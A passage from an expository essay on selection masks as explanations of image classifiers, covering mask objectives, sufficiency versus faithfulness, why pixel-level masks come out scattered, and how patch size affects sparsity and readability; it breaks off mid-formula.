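# Patch selection masks as explanations of image classifiers

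## What a selection mask is and what it claims to explain

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as 0.97 for "3" and 0.03 for "8". Most classifiers are now neural networks with too many internal numbers for anyone to trace a decision by hand, and a high score on test images doesn't show what in the images the network relied on. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer detector that did well on its benchmark but based its decisions on rulers, which appeared in the photographs where dermatologists already suspected cancer.

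A selection mask is one way to catch this kind of fault. It shows a few pieces of an image and hides the rest, and whoever presents it claims that the classifier's answer is based on the pieces shown. If someone had masked those photographs to show only the ruler and the classifier had still answered "cancer", the fault would have been obvious.

The mask is a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every unit that stays visible and a 0 for every unit that is hidden. A unit is the smallest piece the mask can show or hide, and may be a single pixel, a patch (a small square block of pixels with borders fixed in advance) or a region whose borders follow the content of the picture. Because a classifier needs a number at every pixel, hiding a unit means replacing it, commonly with black, the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy or random noise.

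Most methods in this field use two models: a selector that takes the whole image and returns the mask, and a predictor that takes the masked image and returns the class probabilities.

### The smallest selection that keeps the answer

A mask that shows everything would preserve the classifier's answer and explain nothing, so the aim is to show as little as possible. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, state the common objective like this:

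minimise ‖m‖ subject to p(y | xₘ) = p(y | x)

Here x is the image, m is the mask, ‖m‖ is the number of units the mask shows, xₘ is the masked image, and p(y | x) is the probability of class y given the image. The mask should be the smallest one for which the masked image yields the same class probabilities as the whole image.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of p. It can stand for the true relation between images and labels in the world, or for the output of one particular trained model. For a chest X-ray, a mask shows which part of the image is informative about heart disease under the first meaning, and which part matters to this classifier under the second. The classifier may rely on something other than the features that are informative about the disease.

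Exact equality is too much to ask in practice, since hiding almost any pixel shifts the probabilities in some decimal place. Researchers therefore minimise the gap between the two sets of probabilities, and they usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p(y | xₘ). As Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, show in their derivation, the first of these terms does not depend on the mask at all, so it drops out. What remains is −log p(y | xₘ), the ordinary loss for training any classifier. Add a charge for every unit shown and the result is the penalised objective, which Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give in roughly this form:

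minimise the average over all training images of L(f(xₘ), y) + λ‖m‖, where m = s(x)

The selector is s and the predictor is f. The prediction loss L is small when f gives a high probability to the correct class y. The positive number λ is the penalty for showing one unit.

Suppose that showing one more patch would raise the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.95. The loss would fall by 0.054, from about 0.105 to 0.051. That justifies showing the patch if the penalty per patch is λ = 0.01, but not if it is λ = 0.1. The "smallest" mask therefore depends on the penalty its maker chose, and two people explaining the same images can get masks of quite different sizes without either making a mistake. In their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues try several penalties and keep the one that shows the fewest units while accuracy stays within 5% of a model given the full image. Other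 methods use no penalty and set the number of units in advance.

### How a mask differs from a heatmap

Heatmaps are the more familiar way to picture a classifier's reasoning. A heatmap gives every pixel a score, shown as colour over the image, and hides none of them. One of the earliest kinds uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other kinds compute the scores by altering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes.

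A heatmap ranks pixels, but it doesn't show what the classifier would output if the low-scoring ones were removed. Keeping only the top-ranked pixels turns the heatmap into a mask. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) tried the equivalent with words, on a network that rates the aroma of beers from written reviews. They kept as many top-scoring words as their own selection method had needed, and the network's output on those words often fell well short of the level required for the same decision. When they added words until the decision held, the selections were significantly longer than those from their own method. The same can happen with images, because pixels, like words, may be scored one at a time, and the highest-scoring ones may not be enough together to produce the decision.

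A soft mask is between a heatmap and a yes-or-no mask, with values anywhere from 0 to 1. Soft masks are easier to train because a small change in the selector produces a small change in the result. Vandenhirtz and Vogt object that a network can still use the value of a dimmed pixel, even though the pixel may look dark to a person. Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, blends each value with random noise instead of dimming it, which destroys some of the information. But it counts a unit as important only if its mask value is above 0.5, so a unit at 0.4 counts as unselected even though the predictor still receives 40% of its original value in the blend.

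### A predictor built for selections, and a classifier masked afterwards

The same picture of a few visible patches can support two rather different claims, depending on where the predictor came from.

In one setting, the predictor learns from the start to work with masked images, and its answer is the system's answer, so there is no separate model to explain. The mask is meant to show the units from which the predictor computed that answer. The predictor never receives the hidden pixels, which supports this claim, but the selector does see them, and its choice of units can pass on information about them or about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this leakage. A mask is certain to show everything the answer depended on only if the choice of units reveals nothing about the label or the hidden units.

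The other setting starts from a finished classifier, one already trained on whole images, and applies masks to it later. The 2018 paper by Carter and colleagues is a clear example. They look for what they call a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S such that

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where f(x_S) is the classifier's probability for the class in question when every pixel outside S takes its average value, and τ is a threshold such as 0.7. The claim here is hypothetical: this part alone would have been enough. The decision that someone wants explained was made on the whole image, and the masked image is an experiment carried out afterwards.

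A problem with that experiment is that the classifier was not trained on pictures that are mostly grey or black, so, as Jethani and colleagues point out, its training doesn't determine how it should behave on them. The filling can also add evidence of its own. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green fill, which may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe".

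They also distinguish the smallest region that alone lets a trained classifier answer confidently from the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident answer. In their photograph of seals, the first region is a small part of one animal, including parts of the face with whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident of "seal" when it sees only that region. The second region is far larger because every seal in the picture must be removed. "The important part" of an image could mean either region, so a reader needs to know which one is shown.

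### One handwritten digit, from image to answer

The idea of letting the selection vary from image to image got its name from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*. Statisticians had long practised feature selection, in which they pick the variables that are useful across a whole data set. Chen and colleagues proposed instance-wise feature selection, which picks afresh for every single input, and they built a method called L2X to do it. Its aim is

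maximise I(X_S ; Y), where S is the set of k units that the selector picks for X

X is the input, X_S is the shown part of it, and Y is the trained classifier's answer, not the true label. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The objective is to show the k units that most reduce uncertainty about the classifier's answer. Up to a constant, this mutual information equals the average of log p(Y | X_S), so maximising it is equivalent to minimising the prediction loss of the penalised objective, with a fixed budget k in place of the penalty weight λ.

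L2X has features of both settings. It explains a finished classifier, but for most models nobody can compute the probabilities given only part of an input. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network together with the selector and use it as the predictor during training. They return to the finished classifier at the end, as a check.

Chen and colleagues' image experiment uses only handwritten 3s and 8s, and a small network that tells the two apart with 99.7% accuracy. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of brightness values, which they divide into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The selector takes an image and returns one score per patch. The four patches with the highest scores get a 1 and the other 45 get a 0. Each of these 49 entries is then stretched to cover its patch's 16 pixels, and the image is multiplied by the result, pixel by pixel. Sixty-four pixels keep their values, and the other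 720 become 0, which is black. There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49, which is one reason to train a selector instead of trying them all.

The trained classifier then receives the masked image. If it still predicts "8", the four patches pass the test. Across 1,984 test images, the prediction from four patches matched the prediction from the whole image 95.8% of the time and differed on roughly 83 images. Guessing between the two digits would match about half the time.

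An 8 is roughly a 3 with its left side closed, so the patches should lie on the left, where arcs are present in an 8 and missing in a 3. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the 3-against-8 task with several methods and report that only Hide&Seek and one other method consistently selected these places for both digits.

Filling hidden patches with black has a weakness when the evidence is a missing arc. For a 3, the informative patch on the left is empty, and empty patches in these images are already black. The masked image is therefore the same whether the selector shows that patch or hides it, so showing it gives the predictor no evidence that the arc is absent. Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this confusion in their definitions by writing a hidden value as a special symbol, distinct from zero. Hide&Seek fills hidden patches with values drawn at random from other images, so a visible empty patch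 generally looks different from a hidden one.

The red squares in the published Hide&Seek pictures mark the four most important 3 × 3 patches, but they summarise scores for single pixels, which Ellinson and colleagues add up afterwards within a sliding window. The predictor never received an image with only those four patches visible, so its accuracy does not show whether they would be enough.

### Readable, sufficient, and the only thing used

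An explanation is faithful if it shows what the classifier used. A mask may show a part of the image that a person can make sense of, and that part may be sufficient, meaning that the classifier gives the same answer from it alone. Neither property proves that the mask is a faithful explanation, because the classifier may also have used something else in the image, but both are easily mistaken for proof.

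Sufficiency is the easiest to check, because it takes only one run on the masked image for a given filling. However, a sufficient part may not be the only evidence. In a beer review from the 2018 paper by Carter and colleagues, three separate groups of words are each enough on their own for a positive verdict on aroma. Under their method, an image can also have several sufficient parts. Showing only one group as the reason for the decision leaves out the other two, so their method lists sufficient subsets one after another until the rest of the input no longer reaches the threshold.

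The problem is worse when the predictor and selector are trained together, because the accuracy may not come from the shown pixels at all. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X still classified digits with 96.0% accuracy when it could select only one pixel per image.

Readable selections can also be insufficient. In some of the beer reviews, a human annotator had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. A reader would accept these sentences as the reason for the rating, but the network often did not reach its original decision from them alone.

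Sufficient selections can be unreadable. In a 2020 paper, Carter and colleagues studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They looked for the pixels that keep a network at least 99% confident. On average these made up less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels, in patterns that look like nonsense to people. They chose not to tidy the patterns up because they wanted to report what the model responds to, and pushing the selection towards what people find natural could hide the fault they were looking for. Vandenhirtz and Vogt want explanations that people can understand, and they argue that this requires selecting among meaningful parts of the picture. Each position seems reasonable for its purpose. But an unreadable mask might accurately reflect a strange classifier, or it might come from the freedom to pick pixels one by one,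 and nobody can tell which by looking at the mask.

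## Why pixel-by-pixel selections come out scattered

A method that can show or hide each pixel separately usually selects hundreds or thousands of single pixels and small clumps scattered across the picture, and rarely a tidy patch over the object. Some of the causes come from the objective and the design of the selector, and would produce scatter with almost any classifier. Another is the way neural networks react to fine patterns.

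### The penalty counts pixels and ignores their arrangement

The penalised objective includes a penalty of λ for each pixel shown. The penalty for nine pixels is therefore 9λ whether they form one 3 × 3 block or lie far apart, although a person sees a small square in the first case and nine specks in the second.

Two simple counts tell these masks apart. The first is the number of pieces, where a piece is a group of shown pixels connected through shared sides. The second is the length of the boundary, meaning the number of pixel sides that separate a shown pixel from a hidden one. Each pixel has four sides, and every pair of touching pixels removes two sides from the boundary, so

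boundary = 4 × (pixels shown) − 2 × (touching pairs)

The nine pixels in a 3 × 3 block have 36 sides in total. Each of the 12 touching pairs removes two sides from the boundary, so the block is one piece with a boundary of 36 − 24 = 12. Nine isolated pixels are nine pieces with a boundary of 36. Both the number of pieces and the boundary length are worth reporting, because a straight row of nine pixels is also one piece but has a boundary of 20.

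Larger masks have longer boundaries, so comparisons between masks of different sizes should use boundary length per shown pixel. This is 4 for isolated pixels, however many there are, and about 1.3 for the block. A reported number of pieces should come with a statement of whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected, since a checkerboard is a single piece if they do and thousands of pieces if they don't.

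For soft masks the corresponding measure is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. On a yes-or-no mask it equals the boundary length, apart from any sides on the outer edge of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, gives an objective that charges for size and for total variation separately:

minimise f(x altered by z) + λ‖z‖₁ + μTV(z)

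Here z marks the part of the image to remove, with values from 0 to 1, and f is the class score that the removal should lower. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the values in z, and μ is the weight on total variation. Shuffling the values of z around the image would change the third term but not the second. Without the third term, the objective has no penalty that favours a block over scattered pixels.

Compact masks are also extremely rare among masks with the same number of pixels. Of the about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose nine pixels from a 28 × 28 image, only 676 form a 3 × 3 block. A method that isn't designed to favor blocks is unlikely to select one by chance.

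### Neighbouring pixels repeat each other

In photographs, minimising the prediction loss and the penalty together tends to spread the selected pixels out, because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour. Once the predictor has received one pixel of blue sky, the pixel beside it adds almost no information but increases the penalty by the same λ. A pixel further away is more likely to add something new. The argument is weaker where the evidence is fine detail, such as whiskers or printed letters, because neighbouring pixels differ there.

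Redundancy also means that a sparse sample of pixels keeps most of the image's content. Many classifiers take 224 × 224 images, which have 50,176 pixels. Hiding 80% of them leaves about 10,000, as many as in a 100 × 100 thumbnail, which is usually enough to tell a dog from a car.

What those 10,000 pixels show depends on where they are. If they form one square block, their boundary is 400 pixel sides long, and everything outside it is hidden, possibly including the whole object. If they are isolated and evenly spaced, their boundary is 40,000 pixel sides long, and every sizeable object is still visible at a lower resolution. The objective counts both arrangements as hiding 80% of the image.

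### A separate decision for every pixel

The design of the selector can add to the scatter. REAL-X, the method of Jethani and colleagues, computes a probability for each pixel and then makes a separate random draw for each one. Ganjdanesh, Gao and Huang, in *Interpretations Steered Network Pruning via Amortized Inferred Saliency Maps*, write the probability of a whole mask under this design as a product:

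q(m | x) = q₁(m₁ | x) × q₂(m₂ | x) × … × q_D(m_D | x)

D is the number of pixels, and mᵢ is the 1 or 0 for pixel i. Each pixel is drawn independently, so showing one doesn't make its neighbours more likely to be shown. If the selector gives every pixel in a region a probability of 0.2, the probabilities are smooth, but about 41% of the shown pixels will have no shown neighbour on any of their four sides (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

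Pixel-by-pixel selections can come out scattered even without random draws. Ganjdanesh and colleagues applied REAL-X to a CIFAR-10 classifier and displayed each pixel whose selection probability exceeded 0.5, rather than drawing pixels at random. The masks were still incoherent, and some looked random, so the probabilities themselves must have varied sharply from pixel to pixel.

They conjecture that the selections are scattered because nothing in the design makes nearby pixels likely to get similar probabilities. The selector would have to learn this pattern from the data, which they consider infeasible with limited images and training time. For a 224 × 224 image, it must set 50,176 probabilities. The evidence is a handful of example pictures. Deciding each pixel separately allows scatter and makes it harder to unlearn, but a selector of this kind could in principle still return a smooth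 mask, because all the probabilities come from one network that receives the whole image.

### Fine patterns that mislead the network

Scattered selections can also arise when someone optimises a mask against an already trained classifier. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) reported an early example in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They looked for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, adjusting a soft mask step by step to lower the score. For a photograph of a cup, the resulting mask consisted of structured swirls along the rim rather than covering the cup. In another photograph, the sensible thing to delete was a pole, but the mask consisted of sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. In both cases the classifier stopped recognising the image correctly.

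Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to the network's training only on natural images, which leaves it prone to absurd outputs on some unnatural ones. A search over thousands of independently adjustable mask values strongly tends to find such images. Filling the removed parts with a constant colour or noise made the problem worse than blurring them did, because these fillings create sharp contrasts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods in one framework, calls the unwanted masks "adversarial solutions", after the inputs that people design to fool a network. Fong and Vedaldi's remedies included a coarser mask and a penalty on total variation.

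Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues later measured the effect in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. They treat an edge as artificial if it appears in the masked image but not in the original. Their hallucination score is the number of artificial edge pixels divided by the number of edge pixels in the original image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high scores, and strongly smoothed masks scored close to zero. In one photograph of a barn, the unconstrained mask produced the edges of a second barn that was not in the picture.

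Boundary length also matters, because an artificial edge can appear at any pixel side on the boundary if the filling differs from the adjacent pixel. Nine isolated pixels have 36 boundary sides, compared with 12 for a 3 × 3 block.

Kolek and colleagues also score masks by dividing the class probability that survives masking by the amount of information left in the image. On one version of this score, the unconstrained pixel masks came first. They had preserved the classification with the least information, which is roughly the goal of the objective. Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because of the artificial edges. Carter and colleagues, who accept scattered selections as accurate, stress that their method leaves the selected pixels unaltered, but filling in the surrounding pixels can still create edges.

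### An even grid does almost as well as the whole image

Vandenhirtz and Vogt ran a control with no selector and no optimised mask, so redundancy is the only one of these causes that can operate. In every image, they kept single pixels on an evenly spaced grid and set all the others to zero. The share of pixels kept was roughly the average share that their own region-based method needed on the same data. The grid does not depend on an image's content, so it cannot single out any part of the image. They trained a predictor on the gridded images and compared it with the same type of network trained on whole images, repeating each training ten times.

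Two of the four data sets come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-9 is a part of it sorted into nine broad classes. COCO-10 is a ten-class set that Vandenhirtz and Vogt drew from a collection of everyday scenes.

| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy with even grid | Accuracy with whole image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 94.56% | 95.79% | 1.23 |
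| COCO-10 | 40% | 86.79% | 89.36% | 2.57 |
| ImageNet | 50% | 70.66% | 71.22% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet-9 | 30% | 93.89% | 94.45% | 0.56 |

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged all images to 224 × 224 before masking them. Each original pixel became a 7 × 7 area, and a 20% grid keeps about ten of those 49 pixels, so the grid hid very little of the original image. BAM, a set of collages made by pasting objects from one photo collection onto scenes from another, is a fairer test at 20%. Predictors classified the pasted object with 87.56% accuracy from the grid and 89.55% from the whole image.

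An earlier experiment that removed far more of each image supports the same conclusion. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour. They then trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, from scratch on the altered pictures. It still picked the right class out of a thousand 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% on whole images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have stayed this high because pixels are correlated.

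### A learned pixel mask at chance level

The even grid shows that an uninformative mask can do well, but not that a selector would learn one. Better evidence for that comes from *InfoMask*, a learned mask that Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019) designed to locate pneumonia in chest X-rays. Vandenhirtz and Vogt later trained the same method on photographs, with a mask over single pixels.

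On ImageNet-9, the retrained InfoMask reached 94.69% accuracy, about the same as the network that received whole images. Its localisation score, the share of the selected pixels that lie on the labelled object, was 38.55%. A mask placed at random scores 38.52%, because the objects fill about that share of the pictures. On COCO-10, the accuracy was 89.20% and the localisation score 26.02%, against a chance level of 25.47%. In both cases the selector was fully trained, but the positions of its pixels gave almost no information about where the object was.

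Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that InfoMask selects pixels nearly at random and still works because the lower resolution does so little harm to prediction. This fits the even-grid results well. However, InfoMask is not a clean test of yes-or-no selection, because its mask values are either 0 or somewhere between 0 and 1, so the predictor receives many pixels dimmed.

InfoMask doesn't necessarily produce scattered masks either. In the original version, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues derive the mask from a coarse map inside the network, which they enlarge to the size of the image. They reported contiguous areas, and on average 44% of the marked area lay inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around diseased tissue. They also tried a variant that replaced the method's penalty on information with a penalty on mask size. Its masks were scattered, and the share inside the boxes fell to 11%.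 Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.5% to 81.7%.

That comparison is fairly direct evidence that penalizing only a mask's size encourages scatter, even when the mask starts from a coarse map. But the size penalty also made the masks tiny. They missed about 99% of the boxed area, so part of the difference may come from how little they showed.

### Whether the pixel objective is wrongly specified

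Vandenhirtz and Vogt infer from the even grid that the pixel-level objective is "misspecified", meaning that many meaningless masks look like good solutions to it. The inference is sound for their purpose of training a selector to produce masks that people can understand. If a grid that ignores the image's content lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about half a point, a selector that shows the same number of pixels can gain only about half a point by choosing them well, so the objective only weakly rewards finding meaningful pixels.

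The grid is not a solution to the objective as written, though. The objective is to find the smallest selection that preserves each image's probabilities, but the control measures average accuracy at a fixed and rather generous share of pixels. Two predictors can be equally accurate and still disagree on many images, and the experiment doesn't show that 20% or 50% is close to the minimum.

The choice of pixels matters a great deal when the budget is small. Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, at the image's original size. A ResNet18 trained and tested on chosen pixels reached 94.96% accuracy, compared with 51.27% for one trained and tested on random pixels. Some of that gap may be leakage, since the positions of the chosen pixels depend on an earlier network's answer for the image. Even so, the pixel objective clearly favors some pixels over others once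 little redundancy is left. Lowering the budget makes the selection more informative but not more compact, and the chosen pixels still looked like nonsense, so they don't help a reader.

A pixel selector can also localise better than chance. In the same experiments by Vandenhirtz and Vogt, REAL-X had a localisation score of 56.13% on ImageNet-9, well above the 38.52% of a random mask, though its accuracy was lower, at 89.31%. How the selector and predictor are trained evidently matters as well as the objective.

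The main limit on the inference is that the predictor was trained on even grids, so it could have learned to ignore the gaps and treat the remaining pixels as a coarse picture. Networks without that training do far worse on sparse pixels. A ResNet-50 trained on whole images was 0.5% accurate when Hooker and colleagues tested it on the pictures with 90% of their pixels replaced, compared with 63.53% after retraining. Carter and colleagues found that networks trained on whole images scored about 10% on random selections of 5% of the pixels, which is the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and that retraining raised this to between 50% and 54%.

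What we can infer from the grid therefore depends on what p means in the objective. If p is the true relation between images and labels, training a new predictor is a reasonable way to estimate it, and the grid shows how much of the relevant information survives. If p is the output of one finished classifier, the control does not test the objective, because it gave the grids to a different network. The finished classifier might fail on the same grid. If it does, redundancy is a poor explanation for why a scattered mask preserves its answer, and the sensitivity to fine patterns that Fong and Vedaldi reported is a more likely explanation.

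## Choosing the patch size

The simplest way to reduce scatter is to make the selected units larger. A selector that can show only whole square patches cannot show isolated pixels. Researchers must then choose the patch size, and papers that use patches often discuss that choice in no more than a sentence or two.

SUWR, a method by Oosterhuis and colleagues, uncovers an image step by step and bases each choice only on what is already visible. In one series of experiments, it selected single pixels on handwritten digits and 3 × 3 patches on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The images in both collections have 28 × 28 pixels, so the image size did not force the change. Oosterhuis and colleagues explain that single pixels are hard to see in a figure, and that patches make the selected pixels less scattered, make the masks much easier to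 interpret and reduce the number of steps.

The paper reports no experiment, in the main text or the appendix, that tested ease of interpretation by having people look at masks of either kind. The lower scatter is certain because a mask made of whole k × k patches has at most 4/k boundary sides per shown pixel. Patches picked at random would stay within the same limit, so meeting it is not evidence that SUWR found anything coherent. The selected patches can also lie far apart.

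Nine 3-pixel patches cover only 27 of the 28 pixels along each side, and the paper does not explain what SUWR does with the last row and column. Leaving them out gives 81 patches and 55 pixels that no mask can show, while keeping them as thin strips gives 100 units, 19 of them smaller than the rest. For a rival method that shows the same places in every image, Oosterhuis and colleagues instead found the most useful single pixels and then showed the 3 × 3 patch around each one. Those patches can start anywhere and may overlap, so ten of them may show fewer than 90 pixels.

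### One stroke on five grids

In this example, a mask must show all 40 pixels of a digit 1 drawn as an upright stroke, two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. The stroke starts in the fifth row of a 28 × 28 image. The grid starts in the top left corner, and for 3 × 3 patches the thin strips at the right and bottom edges count as units.

| Side of unit | Units in the image | Units needed | Pixels shown | Pixels shown if a patch border splits the stroke lengthwise |
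|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 7 | 63 | 126 |
| 4 | 49 | 5 | 80 | 160 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 392 | 784 |

Larger patches reduce the number of patches in the mask but show far more background. With 3 × 3 patches, 23 of the 63 shown pixels are background, compared with 156 of 196 for 7 × 7 patches and 352 of 392 for 14 × 14 patches. If a patch border splits the stroke, the mask with 14 × 14 patches shows the whole image, so it explains nothing.

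The last column also shows how much the mask size depends on where the grid falls. If the stroke occupies the 14th and 15th columns of the image, a border of the 7 × 7 grid runs between them and the mask shows 392 pixels. Moving the stroke one column to the right reduces this to 196. On the 3 × 3 grid, the same move doubles the count from 63 to 126. The digit and the evidence for it are the same in both positions, so a difference in mask size between two images may come from the grid alone. Shifting the grid by half a patch and repeating the selection tests for this and takes little compute.

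Larger patches leave the selector far fewer masks to choose from. There are about 10²³⁶ yes-or-no masks over 784 pixels, about 560 trillion over 49 patches, 65,536 over 16 patches and 16 over four. With 16 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, a computer could try every mask on an image and would need no selector. Fewer masks also give the selector less room to encode the label in the positions it chooses.

Patch size matters for a method that adds one patch at a time, because larger patches cover the image in fewer steps. Oosterhuis and colleagues allow at most 50 steps on the image collections. Fifty single pixels cover 6% of a 28 × 28 image, while fifty 3 × 3 patches cover up to 57% of it. Uncovering a whole 224 × 224 photograph would take 50,176 steps with single pixels, 5,625 with 3 × 3 patches and 196 with 16 × 16 patches.

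Patches also help the reader, because a patch can show a pattern, while a single pixel has only one brightness value. A 3 × 3 patch can show whether an edge is vertical or slanted, a 7 × 7 patch can contain a corner or a crossing, and a 14 × 14 patch can contain most of one loop of an 8. These examples depend on the image size, though, and a 3 × 3 patch covers very little of a 224 × 224 photograph.

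Larger patches lose small detail, partly because of the penalty λ. If λ applies to each pixel, selecting a 3 × 3 patch adds a penalty of 9λ. A patch with only one informative pixel must then lower the prediction loss by nine times as much as that pixel would have to on its own, so the selector may leave it hidden. If λ applies to each patch, the penalty per pixel falls to λ/9, and the selector will tend to show more of the image. Changing the patch size while keeping λ fixed therefore changes either the penalty per pixel or the penalty per patch, and anyone comparing two sizes should report which one changed.

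### Why sparsity needs a count in pixels

Papers often report how sparse a selection is by counting units, but these counts mean little when the units differ. In an extreme case, the network in *Iterative Patch Selection for High-Resolution Image Recognition* (Bergner, Lippert and Mahendran, 2022) read speed-limit signs in road photographs with 98.5% accuracy from only two patches per photograph. Each photograph was 1,200 × 1,600 pixels, cut into 192 patches of 100 × 100. The network selects patches to save computer memory, not to explain its decisions. Oosterhuis and colleagues also report that SUWR recognised a pair of trousers from two patches, but equal counts don't mean the two selections are equally sparse.

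| Image | Patches shown | Pixels shown | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, Oosterhuis and colleagues | 2 of 3 × 3 | 18 | 2.3% |
| Bag, Oosterhuis and colleagues | 4 of 3 × 3 | 36 | 4.6% |
| Digit 3 or 8, Chen and colleagues | 4 of 4 × 4 | 64 | 8.2% |
| Road photograph, Bergner and colleagues | 2 of 100 × 100 | 20,000 | 1.0% |

The two patches of the road photograph contain about 25 times as many pixels as an entire digit image, but they cover a smaller share of their picture than any other selection in the table. Both the pixel count and the share are worth reporting, because 20,000 pixels are enough to show a complete road sign, while 18 are too few.

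The same problem can arise within a single paper. Oosterhuis and colleagues plot accuracy against selected pixels for the digits and against selected patches for Fashion-MNIST. On the digits, SUWR's lead over the method with fixed places becomes marginal beyond thirty pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, that method is still less accurate with ten patches than SUWR is with six. Six patches contain up to 54 pixels, so selecting six patches isn't necessarily sparser than selecting thirty pixels. Readers can compare the two methods within either plot, but they need to multiply the patch counts by nine before comparing across plots.

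Comparing masks by pixel count favours pixel masks over patch masks. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a patch mask will tend to need more pixels than a pixel mask for the same accuracy. I would not count the extra pixels as a flaw, because they come with a mask that someone can read.

Enlarging images also makes patch sizes confusing. Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged CIFAR-10 images, so a 16 × 16 patch covers only about five of the original pixels. Papers should therefore state the patch size at the original resolution as well.

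### What happens when researchers vary the size

Many of the published findings on patch size come from heatmaps and from networks that work on patches, and fewer come from binary masks. They are still relevant to choosing a patch size for masks, because that choice also depends on how much evidence a patch of a given size can hold.

In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) remove a k × k patch from a photograph, fill the hole with values that fit the surrounding pixels, and measure how the odds of the class change. If the odds fall, the patch was evidence for the class, and if they rise, it was evidence against. They slide the patch over the whole image and score each pixel by averaging the results for all patches that contained it. Larger patches reduce the number of positions to test on a fixed grid, but they hardly do so here because the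 patches overlap. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 positions for a single pixel and 46,225 for a 10 × 10 patch.

Zintgraf and colleagues varied the patch size k on a photograph of an elephant, using AlexNet, an early and well-known image network. Removing a single pixel had an effect, though they had expected none. The single-pixel map traced the animal's outline very clearly, but it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for "elephant" and which against. Larger patches showed this better, and they normally use 10 × 10 as a compromise. They note that the maps for different sizes are not simply averages of one another. That makes sense, because removing one pixel from an ear leaves neighbours that can make up for it, while removing a whole patch removes those neighbours too.

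Zintgraf and colleagues also turned the single-pixel scores into yes-or-no masks by keeping the top 5% of pixels. These masks mostly follow outlines, which does not necessarily mean that the network relies on outlines, because the method could produce some of this pattern by itself. A pixel scores high only if it matters to the class and its neighbours do not predict it, and pixels on an edge are the hardest to predict.

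Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, use that last point to argue for patches. Their method also removes a patch and fills the hole, this time with samples from a neural network that they trained to predict the missing pixels from their surroundings. A single pixel is nearly always predictable from its neighbours, so removing it takes little information away from the classifier, whereas a patch is harder to predict. They use 8 × 8 patches throughout because the maps are easy to understand, and they report that the best size differs from image to image. Their one published comparison of sizes uses a photograph of a dowitcher (a wading bird). They find that the maps become more interpretable as the patches grow, and say that a suitable size shows that the classifier relied on the beak and face.

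Yi and colleagues relied on their own judgement of what is interpretable. They also had a numerical test, which measures how fast the class probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, but they ran it only with 8 × 8 patches, on 5,000 photographs. They suggest trying several sizes to get a more intuitive picture. I think this is risky, because someone who tries five sizes and keeps the most intuitive map will tend to keep the one that agrees with what they already believed about the image. Yi and colleagues warn that smoothing a map makes it more readable but less faithful, and choosing the patch size by eye comes close to doing the same thing.

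*PatchNet* (Radhakrishnan, Uhler and colleagues, 2017) has the most useful numbers on how patch size affects accuracy. Its model has no selector. It classifies every patch of an image separately and averages the results, so no single decision can use anything wider than one patch. The task was to distinguish normal cell nuclei from those with fibrocystic changes, which are benign or pre-malignant, in 128 × 128 pixel images. Accuracy on the validation images was 80.8% with 11 × 11 patches, 81.8% with 17 × 17 and 83.2% with 31 × 31. An ordinary network that received whole images reached 90.5%.

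Larger patches do better here, but the steps between the sizes are small. There were 380 validation images, so the difference between the smallest and the largest patch is about nine nuclei. The prediction loss falls more clearly, from 0.553 to 0.416. Some of the gap to the ordinary network may also come from the averaging, as an example from the appendix suggests. Suppose that every image of one class is black, that every image of the other is black with a white top left quarter, and that the network looks at four patches, one per quarter. Write p₀ for its output on a black patch and p₁ for its output on a white one. Training then minimises

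−log(1 − p₀) − log((3p₀ + p₁)/4)

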